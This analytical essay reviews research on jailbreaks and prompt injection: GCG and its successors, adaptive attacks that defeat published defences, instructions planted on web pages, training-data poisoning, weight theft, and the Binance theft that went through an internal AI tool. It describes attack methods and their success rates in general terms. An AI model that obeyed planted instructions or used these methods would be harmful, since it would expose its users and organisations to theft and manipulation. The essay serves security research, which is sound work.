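Zou and colleagues, three of whom founded the company Gray Swan, say on its website that their paper set off a "gold rush" of research on jailbreaks and defences. The company benefits from that story, but independent counts support much of it. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract every named attack from 932 papers on attacking language models. They found GCG, the attack from Zou's paper, in 376 of them (40%), under 29 different names. Many of those papers may only mention it as background, but no other attack came up as often.

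GCG gave other researchers a method to improve and a score to beat. Zou and colleagues had also released AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings, so anyone with a new attack could report its success rate on the same set. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) lists several successors. AutoDAN generates readable strings, which helps them get past filters that look for gibberish, and AmpleGCG trains a model to generate hundreds of strings quickly. Iyer and colleagues grouped 67 differently named attacks under GCG, including 27 that papers had presented as new.

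GCG seems to have become less threatening. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models resisted the attack better than smaller ones and that strings made for one model still transferred poorly to others, although it also reports the first success against a model with 20 billion parameters, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Transfer to commercial chatbots had been the most alarming result in 2023. Researchers kept using GCG as a standard test even though it was probably no longer the attack companies most needed to worry about.

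### How many papers there are

Iyer and colleagues took their papers from a database run by the AI testing company Promptfoo. These are the papers that described at least one attack on a model in use:

| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 45 |
| 2024 | 194 |
| 2025 | 365 |
| January to early April 2026 | 259 |

Jailbreaks appeared in 712 of these papers and prompt injection in 192, with some papers covering both. There were few such papers in 2022 because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November.

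The database is far from complete. Iyer and colleagues searched it for 26 relevant attack papers cited in another survey and found only 8, so the real totals are probably much higher. The growth rate is also uncertain, because Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria and may have collected recent papers more thoroughly than old ones.

Attack papers also multiplied while research on language models was growing in general. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of preprints about language models rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and early 2025. It identified 14,648 papers on the models' limitations. Security, the topic that includes jailbreaks, ranked fifth behind reasoning, generalisation, hallucination and bias, though its share was growing in preprints.

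Some of the growth was repetition. Moia and colleagues read 436 papers on the security and privacy of language models in full and found that 81 were themselves literature reviews and 156 were suitable studies of particular attacks or defences. Mia and colleagues searched for work on jailbreaks up to August 2026 and found 271 candidates on attacks and 88 on defences. Screening left 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. The ratio of attacks to defences fell from about 3 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, which suggests that attack papers overlapped more, though some of the candidates were off topic.

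### "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

In April 2025, Javier Rando, a researcher at ETH Zurich, had complained about this repetition in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, comparing jailbreaking to ImageNet, a contest in which teams competed to label pictures slightly more accurately. The first jailbreak papers had revealed that models trained to refuse would comply if someone reworded the request, and GCG had shown that software could find such wordings. Many later papers took a model already known to be vulnerable to some method and reported that a variation worked 5% better. Rando noted that researchers still tested models with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors, so the improvements were apparently of little use even to other researchers.

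Rando contrasted this with research on buffer overflows, bugs that let an attacker write data past the end of its allotted memory. After a famous early paper explained how to exploit them, the work that mattered introduced new kinds of exploit or new protections, and researchers didn't write hundreds of papers about further examples. The comparison is a little unfair to jailbreakers, because anyone who found another buffer overflow could record it on Bugtraq or get a CVE number, and OpenAI doesn't give CVE numbers to jailbreaks.

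According to Rando, a jailbreak paper at a major conference should do the following:

- Break a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, using requests that their own policy forbids.
- Reveal a new weakness. Another fictional scenario, another way of encoding a request or a small change that gets around a patch doesn't count.
- Explore new threats as products change, for example in models that accept images or in AI agents.

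GCG, an automated attack, would have passed a test of novelty in 2023 because it showed that software could produce unlimited jailbreaks. The viral fifth version of the DAN prompt would have failed because it only reworded a known trick.

Rando also recorded three replies from colleagues. Some said that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help. Rando agreed, but thought that a public appeal could still make people reflect. Others said that even small advances bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepted this, but wanted those people to work on problems where they would make more difference. The third reply was that models were becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando attributed most of that improvement to closed commercial systems with many components, which are harder for outsiders to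 study. Rando also pointed out that people had broken all of these systems in one way or another.

Rando's post relies on examples and doesn't estimate how many jailbreak papers fail the tests. The 27 supposedly new relatives of GCG fit the complaint. Iyer and colleagues also report that 18% of the attacks mentioned in papers were presented as new, but this is weak evidence about their quality. The average paper mentioned about seven attacks and introduced one or two, so the share would be similar whether the new ones were important or trivial.

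### Attacks that expose weak defences

Even someone who accepts Rando's argument has a good reason to keep attacking, because many published defences don't work. A defence is supposed to withstand every later attack, but reviewers often accept much less. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes an image-classifier defence that a top security conference had accepted. The defence's evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line cut the model's accuracy under attack to zero.

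The largest exercise of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), covered 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues explain that researchers usually test such defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general method such as GCG that they haven't adapted to the defence. A real attacker would study the defence and adjust, so the team did too, using automated searches, models trained to attack, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

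In their original evaluations, most of the 12 defences stopped almost every attack, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on its user's request, the first by marking which text to trust and the second by repeating the request after any outside text. Standard attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence raised this to over 95%. Contest participants found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

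A company can't use these results to estimate how much effort an attack would take, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They also tested each defence separately, whereas companies tend to combine several. But the results do complicate Zhang's case for rewarding defence research. If researchers can publish a dozen defences that fail against a determined attacker, more papers of the same kind would bring the number of defence papers closer to the number of attack papers without making anyone safer. Zhang discusses a similar objection, that defences may be premature while researchers are still learning how systems fail, and replies that researchers have already mapped some areas thoroughly. Zhang also calls for more realistic tests of defences, which would solve part of the problem.

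Nasr and colleagues did not need a fundamentally new kind of attack, which supports Rando's view that the field has enough of them. But these critics are not independent of one another. Nasr and Carlini had both worked on GCG, and Carlini and Florian Tramèr, another of the paper's main contributors, had commented on drafts of Rando's post. The three researchers at ETH Zurich and Carlini had also written *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), which argues that progress has been slow even on simple image problems and that language models have made matters worse.

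### The turn towards agents

Research has since moved towards AI agents. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks by what they achieve. In the second half of 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks got a model to produce forbidden content, and 5% made a system take an action, such as misusing a tool. By early 2026 the figures were 74% and 16%. The number of jailbreaks still rose, but the number of hijacking attacks rose faster, from a very small base.

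Agents also change what researchers have to measure. Mia and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on two small open models set up as agents, with various defences. Sometimes a defence made the final answer safe while the agent's plan, memory or use of tools remained unsafe. A test that checks only the final answer, as most chatbot tests do, would miss this.

The shift began before the public exploits of 2025, such as EchoLeak and Brave's attack on Comet. Greshake and co-authors described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and researchers published two widely used tests of attacks on agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, in 2024. In the December 2023 talk, Kolter conceded that a chatbot's instructions for hotwiring a car, which might not work, were not a big deal. Kolter was more worried about models inside larger systems, where they would process text from people the user had no reason to trust.

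New products are the more likely cause of the change. Researchers couldn't corrupt an agent's memory until agents had one, and Greshake's team needed a chatbot that read web pages before it could hide instructions for it in a page. Mia and colleagues attribute the change to models that can plan, use tools and remember, and to stronger safety training. Newer models refuse many simple harmful requests, so findings about older models may no longer hold.

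Funders probably followed this research rather than prompting it. A grant programme usually takes a year or more to produce papers, but the first attacks on systems that read outside text appeared within months of the products' release. Venture investors were concentrating on agent security by the spring of 2026, about two years after InjecAgent and AgentDojo. AI companies may have had more influence as employers, since Nasr and colleagues included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all had their own agents to protect.

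Public exploits may still have sped up the change by giving academics real cases to study. For example, a paper analysing EchoLeak step by step appeared in the same year as the exploit.

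## Whether attention to demonstrations draws effort away from less visible risks

Critics of stunt hacking and critics of repetitive jailbreak papers both worry that people spend time on attacks that are easy to show when the same time would prevent more harm elsewhere. Effort can be misallocated in this way even when the work itself is good. For example, a company might spend a month fixing a real prompt injection flaw when spending that month on its employees' permissions would have reduced expected harm more.

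The charge against demonstrations combines four claims:

- Attention goes to risks that are easy to show.
- Effort follows attention.
- That effort comes at the expense of other risks.
- The other risks would have repaid the effort better.

The charge is true only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the charge about a 41% chance.

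### Attention and ease of recall

Psychologists have good general evidence for the first claim. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first position for most of them. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K third, and people apparently took that ease as a sign of frequency. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic, and the errors it causes availability bias.

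Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found similar errors in 1978 when they asked people how often Americans died of various causes. People tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and floods, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as asthma and diabetes. Barbara Combs and Slovic then counted articles in two American newspapers and found about three times as many on homicide as on disease, although disease killed around a hundred times as many people. The similarity between newspaper coverage and people's estimates doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may both be more interested in homicide than in disease.

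AI is similarly easy to picture as the culprit. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one expert's prediction of a "bloodbath of AI hacking". Binance didn't publish its account of the theft until November 3, and AI turned out to have played only a small part.

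One commentator's excited reaction is weak evidence about security managers, who have logs and incident reports as well as headlines. Red Hat's 2015 review of named bugs is more relevant, though it covers just a few flaws. It found only a loose match between how well known a bug was and how dangerous it was. A direct test for AI would have experts score how serious each of a year's reported flaws was, using plain written descriptions, and compare the scores with press coverage. The claim would hold if flaws with a video got more coverage than equally serious flaws without one.

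### From attention to effort

Political scientists call the influence of news on which problems people consider important "agenda-setting". In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder secretly edited a week of television news and showed it to volunteers. Those who saw extra stories about weaknesses in national defence came to rate defence as a more important problem.

Changing what the public worries about doesn't always change policy. Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, harmful and rare, and which officials and the public learn about at the same time. He found that their effect depended partly on whether an organised group had proposals ready. Earthquake scientists and engineers could use a large earthquake to argue for safety measures they already wanted, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes. In AI security, vendors of prompt filters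 have a product ready to sell after every demonstration.

The best evidence that publicity itself affects where resources go comes from disaster relief. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined the US government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how much help an earthquake's victims need, so the most likely explanation is that they pushed the earthquake out of the news.

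Companies also seem to spend in response to what they hear about threats. In an IBM-sponsored survey of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, 64% planned to spend more on security after their breach (IBM, 2026). In a May 2026 follow-up with 456 of them, 78% knew of recent reports about advanced models such as Mythos, and 85% said they planned to spend more after learning what such models could do for hackers.

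The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked about different things, a plan to spend doesn't commit a company to spending, and IBM sells security products. News about Mythos also concerned what attackers could do with AI, whereas most of the demonstrations discussed here are attacks on AI. Still, the finding suggests that a company can start budgeting against a particular kind of loss before suffering it.

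The evidence is even weaker for AI vendors, because most of those in the dated cases made their main fixes before anyone published the demonstration. Researchers could adapt Eisensee and Strömberg's method by comparing demonstrations published on busy news days with similar ones published on quiet days, to see whether vendors assigned more engineers to the second group. This would require staffing records that only the vendors have.

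### Whether the effort comes from other risks

Suppose demonstrations do attract effort. Whether this leaves anyone worse off depends on where the effort comes from, as an invented example shows.

A company faces one visible risk and one hidden risk. Without any protection, it would expect to lose 40 to the visible risk and 60 to the hidden one, in millions of dollars a year. Spending *x* units of effort on either risk multiplies its loss by exp(−0.5*x*). The first unit therefore removes 39% of the loss, the second removes 39% of what is left, and so on. If the company spends *v* units on the visible risk and *h* on the hidden one, its remaining loss is

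40 exp(−0.5*v*) + 60 exp(−0.5*h*).

With 10 units in total, the company minimizes its loss, at 8.0, by assigning 4.6 units to the visible risk and 5.4 to the hidden one. At that split, one more unit would reduce the loss by the same amount on either risk.

Now suppose a demonstration makes the visible risk look five times larger than it is. The company plans as if the unprotected loss were 200 instead of 40, and moves 1.6 units from the hidden risk to the visible one. Its actual loss rises by about a third, to 10.8. But if the board also responds to the demonstration by paying for 12 units, the loss falls to 6.5, even though the company still spends too many of them on the visible risk.

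| Case | Total effort | On visible risk | On hidden risk | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate view of both risks | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Visible risk looks five times larger | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| The same error, larger budget | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Accurate view, larger budget | 12 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

The company in the third row is misallocating its effort, since an accurate view would have reduced its loss to 4.9. But it is still better off than if the demonstration had never happened. In this example, a budget of about 11.2 units is enough to offset the error. The argument therefore depends largely on the claim that effort comes at the expense of other risks.

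A larger budget can't make up for every mistake. If the visible risk looked 50 times larger than it is, even a budget of 12 units would leave a loss of 17.6. The extra units also have to come from somewhere, perhaps product development, though that would hurt the company rather than leave a security risk neglected.

Security budgets sometimes grow. Heartbleed brought OpenSSL donations that it probably would not have received otherwise, and most companies in IBM's follow-up expected to increase their total spending, not just reallocate it. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that more than half of breached organisations planned to invest in security and governance tools for AI, an 88% increase on the previous year.

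The claim that demonstrations draw effort away from less visible risks is more plausible in the short term than over many years, because skilled people are harder to add than money. When the PHP Foundation made one repair its top priority, it could ask its security staff to work nights, but it couldn't train new staff within days. Effort is close to fixed over a week or a month, so an urgent demonstration almost certainly delays other work. Over several years, companies can hire more people, and students can choose the field because a demonstration interested them.

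To find out whether demonstrations draw effort away from other risks, researchers would need records of what security teams did before and after a well-known demonstration. Effort was diverted if hours spent on prompt injection rose while hours spent on patching and access reviews fell, but not if those other hours held steady. A company could check this from its own timesheets.

### What attackers plant on web pages

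Even a large hidden risk can be a poor place to put the next unit of effort if no measure would reduce it much. In the second row of the table, an extra unit would prevent a loss of 3.5 if put into the hidden risk and 0.7 if put into the visible one. Nobody can calculate such figures for AI security yet. The nearest substitute is a record of what attackers have done, beginning with indirect prompt injection, which researchers have demonstrated many times.

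Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its staff searched for known injection phrases, used Gemini to discard pages that only discussed the subject, and checked the results by hand. They found many pranks, such as a note asking AI systems to change their tone, along with attempts to promote a business or keep AI crawlers away. A few instructions tried to steal data or delete a reader's files, but these looked more like experiments than serious attacks. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

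Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), working with Giancarlo Pellegrino, made a more precise count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or about 1.2 billion addresses, and a few thousand results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They checked every match and found 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. About one in 124,000 of the Common Crawl pages contained any. The table lists the instructions' purposes, and an instruction can have more than one.

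| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites (hosts) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common instruction was for the AI to return random numbers. Of the 13 meant to steal data, nine were only requests for the system to reveal its own instructions. Many of the rest came from site owners defending themselves against unwanted crawlers. Unit 42 similarly opens an article about such attacks by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

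Khodayari and colleagues also tested planted instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Small models that received a page as plain text obeyed at most 8% of the time. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. In the laboratory tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks that adapted to a defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested. The difference is plausible because the web instructions were mostly crude and nobody had tuned them to a particular target.

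These counts partly support the critics. Greshake and co-authors described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and nearly three years later thieves were hardly using it on the public web. But both studies could find only wording similar to what they searched for. The EchoLeak email read like ordinary instructions to an employee, so both would probably have missed it. Someone who wants one company's files is also more likely to send an email or share a document than to plant text on a public page, and no public archive contains those emails or documents.

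Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it published only the percentage, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found malicious instructions among harmless ones.

### Four risks that are hard to show

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. Common Crawl's web archive supplies much of the training data for models built outside the leading laboratories, so anyone who gets text into the archive may get it into a model. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes propaganda in bulk, almost certainly to influence what chatbots tell people. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November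 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Nobody knows how much these articles have changed any model's answers. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, tested Meta's Llama 3.1, but that model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. Tests on older propaganda gave inconsistent results. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, Llama completed the rest nearly word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had archived almost 10,000 of that site's pages. The archived pages DFRLab checked from a network of Chinese PR firms were empty because they loaded their text in a way the archive's software couldn't read. The number of archived pages is therefore a poor measure of harm. Even a model that can recite an article may not repeat its claims in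 conversation.

*Data poisoning*, an explainer by the security vendor Vectra AI, reports that none of the surveys and analyst reports the company checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens. A security vendor would have good reason to quote an alarming figure if one existed.

Model theft can mean taking a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or training an imitation on its answers. In one large reported case of imitation, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures come from a competitor and don't measure how much of Claude's ability the labs gained.

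Public evidence on stolen weights is mostly about how a theft could work. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that the danger is greater than it seems because an attacker could compress the weights before sneaking them out of a data centre. At one megabyte a second, for example, sending a terabyte takes more than 11 days, but sending a tenth as much takes about 28 hours, which gives defenders far less time to notice. The harm could be severe because a thief could run the model without its developer's classifiers or monitoring, and would have less need for a jailbreak.

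Compromised software components are far better documented, though mostly outside AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that third parties were involved in 48% of data breaches, a 60% increase in a year. Third parties include payroll companies and other suppliers as well as software components, so components account for a smaller share. Cycode, which sells software security, cites IBM's finding that compromise through a supplier was the second most common way into an organisation. Victims took an average of 258 days to find and contain it. AI teams add new suppliers when they download models and plug-ins, as the fake privacy tool on Hugging Face showed.

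Excessive permissions allow a person, program or agent to do more than its job requires. Once an attacker is in, these permissions can turn a small intrusion into a large one. In IBM's research, only 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models and data, and fewer than half were actively securing the accounts that programs and agents use. The damage from excessive permissions is difficult to count separately because an investigator may record a stolen password as the cause of a breach, even if narrower permissions would have made the password nearly useless.

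### What breached companies reported

IBM's survey is the best 2026 evidence on how attackers reach companies' AI systems. Attacks on AI models or applications affected 21% of the organisations surveyed, up from 13% a year earlier, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data), applications or plug-ins. Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI.

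Like the critics, SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) concludes from these figures that the weak point is the same problems with identity, connections and cloud settings that companies have had for years, and "isn't primarily 'someone jailbroke our chatbot.'"

The data support this, but less firmly than the summary suggests. The survey covers only organisations that had suffered a breach, and 21% of 602 is about 126, so each 27% represents roughly 34 organisations. The 92% also needs to be compared with the rate among all the organisations surveyed. If about 60% of them had no access controls on AI, many of the victims would have lacked controls even if controls made no difference. Still, 92% is well above 60%, as one would expect if controls help.

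The categories also overlap. For example, a stranger's email might trick an agent into misusing a plug-in that should have had fewer permissions. Researchers have demonstrated this attack many times, but one company might report it as a prompt injection and another as a compromised plug-in.

Prompt injection, which demonstrators have concentrated on, is evidently not a trivial risk. It was one of the most expensive types of attack on AI, at an average of $5.89 million per incident. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, averaged $6.07 million, and all incidents involving AI averaged $5.33 million, according to Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*.

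We can't tell from these averages which type did the most damage overall, because that also depends on how often each happened. If prompt injection caused five of the 126 breaches, for example, it cost about $29 million in total, while 34 breaches through cloud settings, at an assumed $5 million each, would have cost $170 million. If prompt injection caused 40, it would have cost about $236 million, more than the cloud breaches.

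### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance combined an AI tool with much older methods. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes it using Binance's own account. In June an engineer who worked on the company's wallet systems clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a fake copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

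In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a job site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

On October 20 the attackers used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it broke into the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token, a digital key for installing software on company systems. On October 29 the attackers logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the first engineer's stolen credentials and started their own program. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, the money went from Binance's wallets to addresses the attackers controlled. Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance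 theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. Segal said the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI. He listed the rest as a fake recruiter, a poisoned installer, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and said, "None of it required a model." Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal has a reason to emphasise fake interviews, but Binance's account supports his description.

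Better jailbreak resistance would not have addressed the fake installer, the malware or the token. Running the job assignment on a disposable virtual machine, as Segal recommends, would probably have kept the attackers from getting in through the second engineer's computer. A narrower deployment permission might have stopped the theft even after the attackers had taken over all three computers. Both measures are inexpensive, but neither would make a compelling conference talk.

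The AI tool is harder to judge because Muncaster's article doesn't make clear whether the attackers tricked a model into helping them or used access the tool already had. If they tricked a model, published attacks on agents had already demonstrated almost exactly this. If they used existing access, the tool failed in the same way as the deployment token. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would make sense in either case.

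A $6.3 billion theft is also easy to remember. Someone who now reorganises a security budget around fake job interviews may be giving too much weight to one memorable case, as critics say people who watch exploit videos do. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, and a record of how those began would be a better guide to how such attacks usually start.

To determine whether effort would prevent more harm if directed at less visible risks, researchers would need companies to report breaches in a common format that records every step, including any instruction a model wrongly followed and any permission that made the damage worse. Companies would also need to report their spending on each kind of protection. Researchers could then estimate how much loss an extra million dollars prevents in each area. This might still fail for stolen weights and poisoned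 data, because companies can't report incidents they haven't detected.

### The case for demonstrations

Counting recorded attacks can understate the value of demonstrations, because a warning that works prevents the attacks that would have shown it was justified. EchoLeak had no known victims, so a critic who counts only thefts would conclude that the research was unnecessary.

Criminals may also need years to adopt a technique. SQL injection attacks peaked more than a decade after the technique was first described. Attackers who already use AI seem just as conservative. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted techniques in Verizon's data involved rare or novel methods. But Google expects attacks through hidden instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers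 can automate more of the work.

If Google is right, the demonstrations since 2023 have given defenders several years to prepare. That time is much more useful if defenders limit what their agents can access than if they buy a filter that attackers can bypass. The demonstrations could also teach attackers, but Google found little use of the published data-theft prompts, at least on public pages, which is mildly reassuring.

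Someone could test this defence by listing the techniques criminals used against AI systems over several years and finding out when researchers first demonstrated each one. If researchers had demonstrated most of them publicly long before criminals used them, and organisations that responded lost less than those that did not, the demonstrations would have been worth the effort. If criminals mostly used methods that nobody had demonstrated, the critics would have a stronger case.

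Demonstrations can also make a hidden risk visible. Researchers used to assume that poisoning a large model required corrupting a fixed percentage of its training data, which could mean millions of documents. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 documents were enough for every model size it tested, up to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned models only produced gibberish, and the researchers stressed that this was unlikely to be dangerous in leading models (Fortune, 2025), but the result gave people a memorable number for a risk that had been vague.

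In 2026 a journalist published an invented ranking of the best technology reporters at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated the ranking within 24 hours, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. That is too fast for retraining, so the chatbots had probably found the page by searching the web. DFRLab points out that a developer can block a bad site from search results, but can remove poisoned training data from a finished model only by retraining it at great expense. The demonstration may therefore lead readers to worry about manipulated search results, which are easier to fix than poisoned training data.

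Zenity's attack on Amazon's AgentCore was better at directing people to the underlying fault, a role with far too many permissions. Zenity published it 12 days before the attackers at Binance used an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers, though the two events are unconnected. A company that responded to Zenity's work by checking what its own AI tools could reach would have been looking in the right place, whereas buying a better prompt filter might have missed the problem.
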